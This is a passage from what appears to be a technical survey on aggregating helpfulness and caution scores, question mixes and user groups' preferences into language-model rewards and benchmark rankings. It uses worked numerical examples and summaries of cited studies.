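A weighted sum also makes some balanced options impossible to choose. R3, with scores of (6.5, 6), is more cautious than R1 and more helpful than R2, yet no weights give it the highest total. It comes closest at a weight of 5/9 on helpfulness, where R1 and R2 tie at 6.78 and R3 scores 6.28. More weight on helpfulness widens R1's lead over R3, and less weight widens R2's. Rescaling the attributes doesn't change this, because it only changes the effective weights.

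A defender of weighted sums can reply that R3 should lose. If the model chooses between R1 and R2 with equal probability, its responses average (9 + 5)/2 = 7 on helpfulness and (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 on caution, which is better than R3 on both. In general, whenever an option loses under every set of non-negative weights, some random mixture of the others has a higher average on every attribute. A policy already gives each response a probability, so it can easily produce such a mixture.

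The reply works if only the averages matter. But nobody who asks about the painkillers gets an answer with scores of (7, 6.5). Half get R1, with a caution score of 4, and half get R2, with a helpfulness score of 5. If an answer with a caution score below 5 could lead someone to take a dangerous dose, the very cautious answers other people get don't protect that person. R3 gives everyone at least a 6 on both attributes, so a user could reasonably prefer it.

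### Thresholds, strict priority and the worst attribute

A threshold rule sets a minimum score for one attribute, then picks the remaining response that scores highest on another. If caution has to be at least 5, R1 is excluded, and R3 beats R2 on helpfulness by 6.5 to 5. The rule doesn't need an exchange rate between the attributes, but someone has to choose the minimum, and small differences around it can change which response wins. If another grader gives R1 a 6 for caution, as in the earlier example, R1 passes and wins. Caution above the minimum doesn't count, so a caution score of 9 doesn't help R2.

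The developer also has to decide whether the minimum applies to each response or to the average. The coin toss between R1 and R2 averages 6.5 on caution, so it meets a minimum of 5 on average, even though half of its responses score below 5.

Girgis and colleagues set a limit on how often a response may break a rule. In one test, a simulated agent crosses a grid with patches of lava, and the limits for stepping on lava and for running low on battery are both 1 percent. The algorithm raises the penalty for breaking a rule when violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they don't, so the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and training finds the weight. The method met the limits better than adding the rewards before standardising them across the grid, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without reducing performance on the main task. But it still permits some violations,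 and a 1 percent limit doesn't control which users receive the bad answers.

A reward can also be given only when another reward reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues gave credit for a short answer only if it was also correct. With GDPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's 55.4, and the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Changing the weight on length also had steadier effects under this rule. The rule has a drawback that Olaleye and colleagues point out for a similar design. If several rewards drop to zero whenever an answer is wrong, the design itself makes them correlated, and the weighted sum counts part of the same success several times.

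Strict priority ranks the attributes and uses each one only to break ties on those before it. If caution comes first, R2 wins, and if helpfulness comes first, R1 does. Putting caution first suits someone who would never give up any caution for more helpfulness, but few people would follow it literally, because a response with caution 9.1 and helpfulness 0 would beat R2. When grades have decimals, exact ties are rare, so the second attribute hardly ever counts, and a slight grading error on the first can decide the result. Setting a minimum for caution and then choosing the most helpful response that meets it keeps some of the priority without these extremes.

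A worst-attribute rule scores each response by its lowest attribute score, which is 4 for R1, 5 for R2 and 6 for R3, so R3 wins. The same idea applied to groups of people is called the max-min rule. Under this rule, a strong attribute can't make up for a very weak one, but the rule ignores the user's weights and gives no credit for improving any score except the lowest. The result also depends on the scales. If a grader scored caution from 0 to 100, the caution scores would be 40, 90 and 60, helpfulness would always be the lowest score, and R1 would win.

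*STAGE* uses a softer version, which gives more weight to each response's lower-scoring attributes but still counts the others. With the painkiller scores divided by 10, its formula gives 0.59 to R1, 0.66 to R2 and 0.62 to R3. R3 moves up to second place, behind R2, and the formula again doesn't use the user's own weights.

These rules are also harder to use in training than a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a rule ranks policies by their average scores on each attribute, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum of those averages. Strict priority, thresholds and the worst-attribute rule therefore can't be turned into one reward, except in trivial cases such as when one attribute is always the lowest.

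A developer can still reward each response by its own lowest score, but this differs from scoring a policy by the lowest of its average scores. The first rule gives the coin toss between R1 and R2 an average of 4.5 and ranks it below R3, at 6. The second gives the coin toss 6.5, the lower of its two averages (7 and 6.5), and ranks it above R3. Training for the second rule requires an algorithm that tracks the averages as the policy changes.

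## Averaging scores over questions

A system's average weighted score depends on the mix of questions in the test as well as on the preference vector. Suppose system X scores 8 on each routine question and 1 on each emergency, such as a question from someone who has already taken too many painkillers, while system Y scores 7 on every question. On a test with nine routine questions and one emergency, X averages 7.3 and Y averages 7.0. If three of the ten questions are emergencies, X's average falls to 5.9 and Y ranks higher.

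The mix of questions therefore acts as a second set of weights. An ordinary mean gives each type of question a weight equal to its share of the test, and X wins only if emergencies make up less than one seventh. Developers seldom state these weights, because they follow from whichever questions someone collected.

Even when the test questions match the mix that people really ask, a plain mean treats every question as equally important. In the first test, Y wins if an emergency question matters more than 1.5 times as much as a routine one.

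### Whose questions fill the test

The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, point out that relying on an aggregate score means assuming that test conditions match the conditions of use. On public leaderboards, volunteers supply the questions. On LMArena, for example, visitors ask a question, see two models' answers and judge which is better. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these judgments from April to July 2025. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned software development or AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and visitors picked a winner for 79 percent of them. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" came up 205 times.

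ChatGPT's users ask for different things than LMArena's. Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI figures in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*: 28.1 percent of requests are for practical advice and 4.6 percent are for coding help. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million conversations shared by volunteers in the United States, health is the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. The comparison with LMArena is rough because these studies use different categories and periods, but the difference in programming's share is large.

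The mix of questions affects how models rank. Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately in each of 53 categories and compared these rankings with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for subjects such as home maintenance, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

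Groups of users also ask different things. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of an earlier study, reports that women used ChatGPT more for writing and practical guidance, and men more for technical help and finding information. Two groups can therefore need different models even if they have the same preference vector. Suppose emergencies make up 10% of group A's questions and 30% of group B's, and both groups would give X and Y the scores above. X then averages 7.3 for group A and 5.9 for group B, while Y averages 7.0 for both, so X is better for group A and Y is better for group B.

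If the test takes half its questions from each group, 20 percent are emergencies and Y wins 7.0 to 6.6. If group A supplies nine questions for every one from group B, only 12 percent are emergencies and X wins 7.16 to 7.0. A group that submits more questions gains influence over the result, even if nobody decided to give it a larger group share.

One remedy is to publish the results for each type of question and let users decide how much each type counts. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people select categories, weight them and read the prompts in each one. A company making a tutoring app, for example, can remove the programming questions.

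*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single ranking but requires that, for any k, no model outside the top k is preferred to all k of them by more than 1/k of users. In the paper's example, 60 percent of users rank six models from a to f and 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. LMArena's method puts a, b and c on top, so someone in the minority who tries the top three finds only the models they like least. This ranking breaks the rule at k = 3, because 40 percent of users prefer f to all of the top three, and the limit is 33 percent. The paper's method guarantees the property only up to a constant factor, though it came closer in experiments based on LMArena data.

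### When weights change with the question

A developer can calculate a model's average weighted score from its average attribute scores only if the preference vector is the same for every question. PrefDisco's profiles, for example, change with the question.

Suppose a user cares only about helpfulness on one question and only about caution on the next. Systems M and N have the following scores for helpfulness and caution:

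| Question | Weights | Scores of M | Scores of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (9, 1) | (1, 9) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (1, 9) | (9, 1) |
| Mean | (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

M's weighted score is 9 on both questions, so its true mean is 9. N's is 1. But multiplying the mean weights by the mean scores gives 5 for both systems. The missing part is the covariance between weights and scores:

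mean weighted score = sum over attributes of (mean weight × mean score + covariance of weight and score)

An attribute's covariance is the average, over questions, of its weight's difference from the mean weight times its score's difference from the mean score. It is positive when a system scores higher on the attribute on questions where the attribute matters more. For M, the covariance for helpfulness is (0.5 × 4 + (−0.5) × (−4)) / 2 = 2. The covariance for caution is also 2, so M's total is 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. For N, both covariances are −2, so the total is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.

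Less extreme weights have the same effect. Suppose group B has its usual vector (0.3, 0.7) for the painkiller question but (0.9, 0.1) for a recipe. One system scores (5, 9) on the painkiller question, like R2, and (9, 4) on the recipe question, like R1. Its average score is (7.8 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.15. A second system has these scores swapped, so it is more cautious about the recipe than the painkiller, and it averages 5.45. Both systems have mean scores of 7 for helpfulness and 6.5 for caution, so the product of the means, using group B's mean weights of (0.6, 0.4), is 6.8 for each.

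The covariance term is zero if the weights or the scores are the same for every question, or if the two are uncorrelated. Otherwise, a developer has to keep the scores for each question, or at least for each group of questions with the same weights, because a model's average caution doesn't show whether it is cautious when caution matters most.

### Attributes that don't apply

There may be no sensible way to grade an answer for caution when the request is for a synonym. A developer can give caution a zero, give it full marks, or leave it out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If group B gives an answer 8 for helpfulness, the overall score is 2.4, 9.4 or 8, respectively.

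Giving every system a zero or full marks for caution on a question adds the same constant to each score, so it can't change the ranking on that question. But it makes the question count for less than it would if the developer left caution out, because a one-point difference in helpfulness then moves group B's score by 0.3 points instead of a full point. Suppose one system is 2 points more helpful on the synonym question, and another has a weighted score 1 point higher on a medical question. With a zero or full marks for caution, the first system gains only 0.6 points on the synonym question, so the second has the higher average. If the developer leaves caution out, the first system gains 2 points and has the higher average.

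PrefDisco leaves out irrelevant attributes. This is reasonable if users care just as much about getting a good answer on questions where they don't need caution as on other questions. But it also makes the weights vary by question, so the covariance term matters again.

Averaging each attribute over only the questions where it applies, then weighting those averages, gives another result. Suppose helpfulness is 8 on the synonym question and 6 on the medical one, and caution is 9 on the medical question. Scoring each question first gives group B a score of (8 + 8.1) / 2 = 8.05. Averaging the attributes first gives 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.4, because caution keeps its full weight of 0.7 even though it applies to only one of the two questions.

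### Rescaling each question

Some questions are harder than others, and developers may want to correct for this. Subtracting the average score on each question is harmless if every system answers the same questions, because it shifts every system's score by the same amount. Dividing by the spread of scores on each question is riskier, because questions on which systems differ slightly then count as much as questions on which they differ greatly.

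With two systems, min-max rescaling gives the better system 1 on each question and the other 0, regardless of the size of the gap. When three of the ten questions are emergencies, X leads by one point on seven questions and trails by six on the other three. Y therefore has the higher average on the original scores, 7.0 to 5.9, but X has the higher average after rescaling, 0.7 to 0.3.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a similar example. Model A fixes a critical medical error, which is worth 100 units, while model B makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. B wins two of the three prompts, but A adds 100 units of value in total and B adds 0.4. A scale from 0 to 10 can't represent a difference this large either, so a developer who uses one has to give the medical question a larger weight.

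To measure such differences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, collecting over 25,000 answers. A reward trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a reward trained only on which response won. The annotators never paid anything. Dollar amounts from different people are also hard to compare, so the researchers divided each person's answers by their standard deviation.

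### Averages and minima

If a developer averages scores over both questions and groups, the order makes no difference as long as the weights stay the same. If the developer instead takes the minimum over groups, the order can decide which system scores higher. Suppose system P gives groups A and B scores of (10, 0) on one question and (0, 10) on the next, while system Q gives both groups 4 every time. Averaging over questions first and then taking the minimum gives P a 5 and Q a 4. Taking the minimum on each question first and then averaging gives P a 0 and Q a 4.

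| Rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over everything | 5 | 4 | P |
| Average each group over questions, then take the minimum | 5 | 4 | P |
| Take the minimum on each question, then average | 0 | 4 | Q |

The average of the minima can never be higher than the minimum of the averages, because no group scores below the minimum on any question. The choice between them depends on whether good answers can make up for bad ones. If the same people ask both questions and little is at stake, everyone does better with P. If different people ask them, or a zero means serious harm, a 10 on one question doesn't make up for a zero on the other.

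The same choice arises with attributes. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) report both a mean and a worst-case score for how well models follow several preferences at once in *MATO*. Their method raises the weight of any preference the response has neglected so far, but penalizes moving far from the user's own weights. They tested it on 945 questions, each with four randomly assigned preferences of equal weight. GPT-4o graded every response from 1 to 5 on each preference.

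Luo and colleagues used three summaries. The first is the average of the four grades. The second is the lowest of the four, taken for each response and then averaged over questions. The third is the share of responses with at least 3 on every preference. These are the results for one small model, Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Average grade | Average lowest grade | Share with at least 3 on everything |
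|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences listed in the prompt | 3.07 | 2.00 | 31% |
| Linear Alignment | 2.78 | 2.11 | 37% |
| MATO | 3.23 | 2.25 | 39% |

Linear Alignment, which steers the model's choice of words as it writes, scores lower than simple prompting on the average but higher on the other two measures. But this reversal depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the two methods tied on the lowest grade and prompting was slightly ahead on the third measure. MATO came first or tied for first on every measure with both judges.

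The worst-case figure is still an average over questions, so it can hide very bad answers. On the larger Qwen3-8B, MATO's average lowest grade was 3.42, but a quarter of its responses scored below 3 on at least one preference.

### How the choice of summary changes rankings

Researchers who combine several tasks into one benchmark face the same choices, with tasks in place of questions. According to Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, the usual method is the arithmetic mean. Two earlier papers criticized it. *What are the best systems?* (2022) found that which systems ranked best depended on the aggregation method, and *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offered eight alternatives from voting theory, partly because the mean treats tasks of different complexity equally.

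Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, found the largest recent effect when they compared rankings by mean and minimum score on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 models and ten tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, but their top fives shared no models, and one model moved 21 places. On a second leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on difficult mathematics.

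The HELM Lite result partly reflects the tasks' scoring scales. Gilda and Gilda note that the lowest scores came from tasks such as translation, where even a top model scored only 0.26. Translation is scored with BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference translation, so good translations can still score far below 1. Ranking models by their minimum score may therefore mostly rank them by their translation scores.

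Gilda and Gilda recommend using the minimum score only where failure on one quality undermines the others, as when a fluent answer is false. They suggest other rules for independent abilities, such as performance in English and in Spanish. Most of HELM Lite's tasks seem closer to this second type. Mainly, they want researchers to state which rule they used and why.

The choice of mean made little difference to rankings on other benchmarks. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, uses the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily than the arithmetic mean does. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have a harmonic mean of 54 and an arithmetic mean of 70. But the harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means ranked its 26 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.995.

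In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), switching from a sum to a geometric mean changed the benchmarks' weights much more than the models' ranking. When the energy used on seven benchmarks was summed, a programming test accounted for 25 to 29 percent of the total and an instruction-following test for only 3 to 5 percent. With the geometric mean, the seventh root of the seven values' product, each benchmark contributed 9 to 20 percent of the variation between models. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.985.

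These results are compatible. If the same models do well on every task, almost any summary puts them in the same order. The choice of summary matters when models have different strengths, as X and Y do. Two rankings can also correlate highly across the whole list and still differ at the top, where most people choose a model.

Averaging each model's rank instead of its score avoids the problem of different scales, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on a history test by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of output. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus dropped a place for speed and fell behind GPT-3.5 overall. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

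### How many questions a test needs

A test with few questions may, by chance, have a different mix of questions from real use. Suppose one in ten real questions is an emergency, so X is truly better by 0.3 points on average. If a developer draws ten questions at random, about 26 percent of such tests will have two or more emergencies, and Y will win. Another 35 percent will have none, and X will win by a full point. With 100 questions, Y wins only about 7 percent of the time.

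The standard error of the average difference between two systems is the standard deviation of the difference across questions, divided by the square root of the number of questions. For X and Y, that standard deviation is 2.1, so the developer needs about 200 questions before a gap of 0.3 is twice its standard error. Real scores also vary within each type of question, which usually raises the number of questions needed.

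*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for building data dashboards, ranked eight models on 120 tasks and then repeated the ranking on random subsets of those tasks. Agreement with the full ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.810 with 25 tasks to 0.945 with 100. This corresponds to about 2.7 of the 28 model pairs being reversed with 25 tasks, and about 0.8 with 100. Since the subsets come from the same 120 tasks, agreement with a ranking on completely new tasks would probably be lower.

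A developer can collect more emergencies than a random sample would contain, then give them their real share of the weight, so that the average doesn't depend on how many emergencies happened to be drawn. But giving a few questions a lot of weight makes the average less precise. If the weights sum to 1, the effective number of questions is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. A test with 90 routine questions and ten emergencies that together get half of the weight is only as informative as 36 equally weighted questions, assuming that scores vary equally on both types.

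Several results from the same question also shouldn't count as separate questions. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether language models could predict differences between countries in surveys, using 14,388 comparisons based on 60 questions. Questions with more answer options produced more comparisons. Among predictions with a clear verdict, giving each question equal weight raised the share that were wrong from 62.3 to 63.7 percent. Zerhoudi estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because errors on the same question tend to be correlated.

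Small samples also bias worst-case summaries downward. Suppose a model's true score is 7 on each of ten tasks, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten measured scores is about 6.2 on average, so the model appears to have a weakness it doesn't have. Testing more tasks with the same number of questions each makes this worse, because there are more chances for an unusually low score.

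## Combining the scores of different groups

After averaging over questions, a developer has one score per group for each response or system and needs to combine them into a single signal. The usual rule is a weighted mean, which weights each group's score by its group share. Suppose that in the painkiller example group A has a share of 0.6 and group B has 0.4. R1 then scores 0.6 × 8.0 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 7.0, ahead of R2 at 6.6 and R3 at 6.3.

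The developer could also average the preference vectors first. The mean vector is 0.6 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.4 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.6, 0.4), which gives R1 a score of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 again. The two methods always agree, because each attribute contributes

share of A × A's weight × attribute score + share of B × B's weight × attribute score

to the combined score, and this equals the mean weight times the attribute score. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, build on this result. If everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features, a developer who wants to maximise the weighted total of people's welfare needs only their average vector.

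The shortcut requires the groups to accept the same attribute scores. If group B's own graders gave R1 a 3 for caution, the developer would have to calculate each group's score from its own grades before averaging. The shortcut also works only for the mean. A rule based on the worst-off group requires each group's score separately.

### What a group share stands for

R1 beats R2 only if group A's share is above about 51 percent. With equal shares, the mean vector is (0.55, 0.45), and R2 scores highest at 6.80, followed by R1 at 6.75 and R3 at 6.275. The choice of shares can therefore change which response wins, and a share can represent several things.

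Suppose 60 percent of users belong to group A, but each member of group B asks three times as many questions. Suppose also that 80 percent of the people who label the training data come from group A.

| What the share measures | Share of A | Share of B | R1 | R2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7.00 | 6.60 | R1 |
| Equal weight per group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.75 | 6.80 | R2 |
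| Number of questions asked | 0.33 | 0.67 | 6.33 | 7.13 | R2 |
| Amount of data supplied | 0.80 | 0.20 | 7.50 | 6.20 | R1 |

Counting people gives everyone the same influence, but a small group with unusual priorities can lose on every question. Equal weight per group helps small groups, but it gives each member of group B 1.5 times the influence of a member of group A. It also makes the result depend on how the groups are divided. If the developer split group B into younger and older halves, each of the three groups would get a third of the weight, so group B's total share would rise from half to two thirds even though nobody's priorities had changed.

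Shares based on usage favour the heaviest users. People who rarely use a model because it serves them badly have little influence on its next version, which may then serve them even worse.

Groups are often weighted by their share of the data without anyone deciding that they should be. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a developer who pools everyone's feedback already sets the weights by choosing the labellers. The HelpSteer2 ratings, for example, came only from the United States.

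### From the mean to the minimum

The max-min rule picks the response whose lowest group score is highest. The lowest group scores are 5.5 for R1, 5.8 for R2 and 6.15 for R3, so it picks R3. A weighted mean would not pick R3 for any values of the groups' shares, because no weighting of the two attributes ranks R3 first.

Choosing between R1 and R2 by coin toss gives both groups a higher average score than R3. Group A gets (8.0 + 5.8) / 2 = 6.9 instead of 6.4, and group B gets (5.5 + 7.8) / 2 = 6.65 instead of 6.15. A developer who applies the max-min rule to these averages would therefore reject R3, which wins only if the rule applies to each response separately. When the rule applies to averages, the best policy gives R1 about 44 percent of the time and R2 about 56 percent, and both groups average 6.78.

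Between the mean and the minimum lies a family of rules called power means. For two groups, the combined score is

(share of A × (A's score)^p + share of B × (B's score)^p)^(1/p)

where p sets how much a low score counts. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, the lowest score matters more, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Values above 1 favour the group that is already better served. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the product rule, which raises each group's score to the power of its share and multiplies the results.

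| Rule, with equal shares | R1 | R2 | R3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 6.75 | 6.80 | 6.28 | R2 |
| Product rule (p = 0) | 6.63 | 6.73 | 6.27 | R2 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 6.52 | 6.65 | 6.27 | R2 |
| Minimum (p = −∞) | 5.50 | 5.80 | 6.15 | R3 |

R3 overtakes R2 only when p falls below about −7.8. Moderate concern for the worse-off group doesn't change the winner, because R2's score isn't very low for either group.

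When two groups have equal shares, the product rule gives equal weight to changes by the same factor, so raising one group's score from 2 to 3 makes up for lowering the other's from 9 to 6, because 2 × 9 = 3 × 6. A score of zero from any group with a positive share makes the product zero. The ranking stays the same if one group grades from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, whereas the mean would mostly reflect that group's scores. But adding the same number of points to all of one group's scores can change the ranking under the product rule, but not under the mean.

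### Minorities inside a group

All of these rules protect only the groups the developer has defined. In the earlier example with age labels, 70 percent of younger users and 30 percent of older ones have group A's vector, and the rest have group B's. The lower of the two age groups' averages is 6.25 for R1, 6.4 for R2 and about 6.23 for R3.

The max-min rule therefore picks R2, but everyone with group A's vector scores R2 at only 5.8. The same rule applied to individuals would pick R3, which nobody scores below 6.15. A developer who reports only the worst group's average could miss these low scores for R2, because the people who give them are spread across both age groups.

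Smaller groups reduce the problem, but their averages are noisier, so a max-min rule may respond to a group that scored low by chance.

### Exaggeration and guaranteed minimums

Groups that know the rule may have a reason to misstate their preferences. With equal shares, R2 wins by 0.05 points, and group A scores it at 5.8. If group A exaggerates slightly and reports the vector (0.82, 0.18) instead of its true (0.8, 0.2), the mean vector becomes (0.56, 0.44), and R1 wins by 6.80 to 6.76. Group A prefers R1, which it scores at 8.0 with its true vector.

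Under the max-min rule, a group can gain by lowering all its scores. If group A marked every response down by 2 points, its scores for the three responses would be 6.0, 3.8 and 4.4. R1 would then have the highest worst-group score, 5.5, and group A would again get its favourite.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random, with probabilities the designer fixes in advance, and chooses what that person wants. With equal probabilities for groups A and B, this is the coin toss between R1 and R2. Exaggerating doesn't help group A, because it already gets R1 whenever it is picked. The coin toss has an average score of 6.775 across the groups, slightly less than R2's 6.80.

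A developer can run such a lottery without training a separate model for each person. The paper proves that a single model can match the lottery's expected benefit to every person, or come as close as desired. But it also shows that, in the worst case, the lottery loses almost all of the benefit achievable with the best weighted mean. Large losses can occur when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, because the lottery usually follows the majority.

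A designer can also maximise the weighted mean while guaranteeing each group a minimum average score. Suppose the groups' shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and each group must average at least 6.5. Always giving R1 fails because group B gets only 5.5. The best policy gives R1 about 57 percent of the time and R2 the rest, so group A averages 7.04 and group B exactly 6.5. The weighted mean falls from 7.0 to 6.83.

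Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a guarantee works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In this example, group B's weight rises from 0.40 to about 0.57 while group A's stays at 0.60. At these weights, R1 and R2 tie, and the required minimum determines how often the policy gives each one. Raising the minimum to 6.78, the highest level both groups can reach, produces the max-min policy.

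The researchers then compared these rules using people's real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses. In each domain, they estimated every participant's weights on 5 to 20 features. The language model data came from 2,387 annotators, and a text-embedding model helped reduce the responses to 15 interpretable dimensions. The researchers used the estimated weights to calculate how much each person would gain under each rule, compared with a model that chose at random between two options.

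For language model responses, the utilitarian rule (which maximises average benefit), ordinary training on pooled feedback, and random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. A guaranteed minimum prevented such losses but lowered the average benefit, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

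Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit in all four domains, so the worst case in the proof didn't arise. In the kidney and food data, people mostly differed in how strongly they held their preferences, while in the other two domains they often wanted opposite things. These results depend on the estimated weights, which can be poor when they come from one person's choices, as the PRISM data showed. The calculations also leave out anything people care about that the chosen features don't capture.

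### Adjusting the weights during training

Group shares can also change as a model learns. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared a rule of this kind with the mean, the minimum and the maximum. In their federated setup, each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server, which combines them and trains the model.

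The groups were countries, and the 2,554 multiple-choice questions came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. A small model, Gemma-2B, predicted what share of people would choose each answer, or ranked the answers by popularity. It gave the same prediction for every country, and the researchers compared this with a separate model's estimates of each country's answers.

They measured rankings with a Borda score, which gives credit for each answer in the correct position and more credit for the top positions. A perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results when the Borda score also served as the training reward:

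| Rule used in training | Average country | Worst country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule did best on average, but the plain mean did best for the worst-scoring country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but the table lists 0.61 as its average.

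Most other differences were small. When the model predicted the shares and the reward measured the distance between two distributions, the mean, minimum and adaptive rules all produced an average distance of 0.05 and a worst-country distance of 0.06. With another ranking reward, training on the maximum gave the worst country its best Borda score, although that rule counts only the highest country score. This suggests that the countries' answers were similar enough that improving the score for one also improved it for the others. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

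The same team developed the adaptive rule further. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, repeat these steps throughout training:

1. The model answers a batch of questions, and the server sends its answers to every group.
2. Each group returns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well each answer matches its members' estimated preferences.
3. The server calculates a fairness index. For each question, it divides the standard deviation of the groups' rewards by their mean, squares the result, adds 1 and takes the reciprocal. It then averages over questions.
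4. If the index is at least 0.99, the server uses the plain mean of the rewards. Otherwise, it gives each group a weight proportional to e^((1 − h) / 0.1), where h is the group's past record, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.
5. In the second case, it multiplies each group's reward by its weight, raises e to that power, averages the results over groups and takes the logarithm. With rewards and weights this small, the outcome is close to a weighted sum divided by the number of groups.
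6. The server trains the model on the combined reward and updates each group's record to 80 percent of the old record plus 20 percent of its latest average reward.

A small difference in the groups' past records has a large effect on their weights. Suppose a policy has always given R1. With the painkiller scores divided by 10, group A's record is 0.80 and group B's is 0.55. Group B then gets about 92 percent of the weight, which pushes the policy towards R2. As group A's record falls, weight moves back to it.

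The fairness index measures only how equal the rewards are. It is 0.967 for R1 and 0.9996 for R3, but a response that both groups graded 2 out of 10 would get a perfect 1.

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, using the country data and a survey of demographic groups in the United States. They report that it raised the worst group's score by up to 28 percent compared with the mean. That figure matches the country-ranking results for Gemma-2-2B:

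| Gemma-2-2B ranking answers | Average country | Worst country |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| After fine-tuning on the most common answers | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| Further training with the mean | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| Further training with the minimum | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| Further training with APPA | 0.511 | 0.461 |

APPA's gain over the mean is large partly because the preliminary fine-tuning had made the model worse. Compared with the original model, APPA improved the worst country's score by only about 6 percent. On the country data, APPA still had the highest average and worst-country scores of the three rules for every model, in both predicting and ranking answers.

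The results were less consistent for the American groups. In the ranking task, APPA never had the best worst-group score. Training on the minimum did better than APPA for two of the three models, and fine-tuning alone did better than APPA for Gemma and the smallest model. When the smallest model predicted the distribution of answers, training on the minimum gave a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780).

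Training on the minimum can leave the worst group worse off than training on the mean. When Gemma predicted the distribution of answers by country, the worst country scored 0.808 with the minimum and 0.812 with the mean. Training used the lowest of the countries' rewards for each answer, but the final score was the lowest of the countries' averages, and the two can favour different policies. Training on the minimum also uses only one group's reward for each answer, so the model has less to learn from.

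APPA gives every group the same initial weight, so a small country starts with as much influence as a large one. It then gives more weight to groups with lower rewards, whatever the reason. A group's rewards may be low because the model serves it poorly, because its members disagree with everyone else, or because the separate model estimates its preferences badly. In the last case, the extra weight amplifies an error.

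### Groups with their own requirements

In *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025), each group sets its own attribute weights, its own power p for combining the attribute scores, and the minimum combined score it requires. Together these define a target set of all the combinations of average attribute scores that the group would accept. The power mean here combines attributes within a group, so a group with a very low p wants no attribute to be weak.

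Training moves the model's average scores towards these sets. Suppose groups A and B both combine attributes with a plain weighted sum and require at least 6.5. A policy that always gives R1 scores 8.0 for group A, which is enough, but falls one point short for group B. The shortest way to reach a combination group B accepts is to raise helpfulness and caution in proportion to its weights, 0.3 and 0.7, so the next round of training uses those weights. If the policy moves too far and always gives R2, it falls short for group A, and the next round uses group A's weights, 0.8 and 0.2. Choosing between R1 and R2 by coin toss satisfies both groups, with average scores of 6.9 for A and 6.65 for B.

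Each round therefore needs only a weighted sum, even if the groups' rules are nonlinear. This saves a lot of computation because a developer can train one model per attribute, then combine the models' predictions with new weights in every round without further training.

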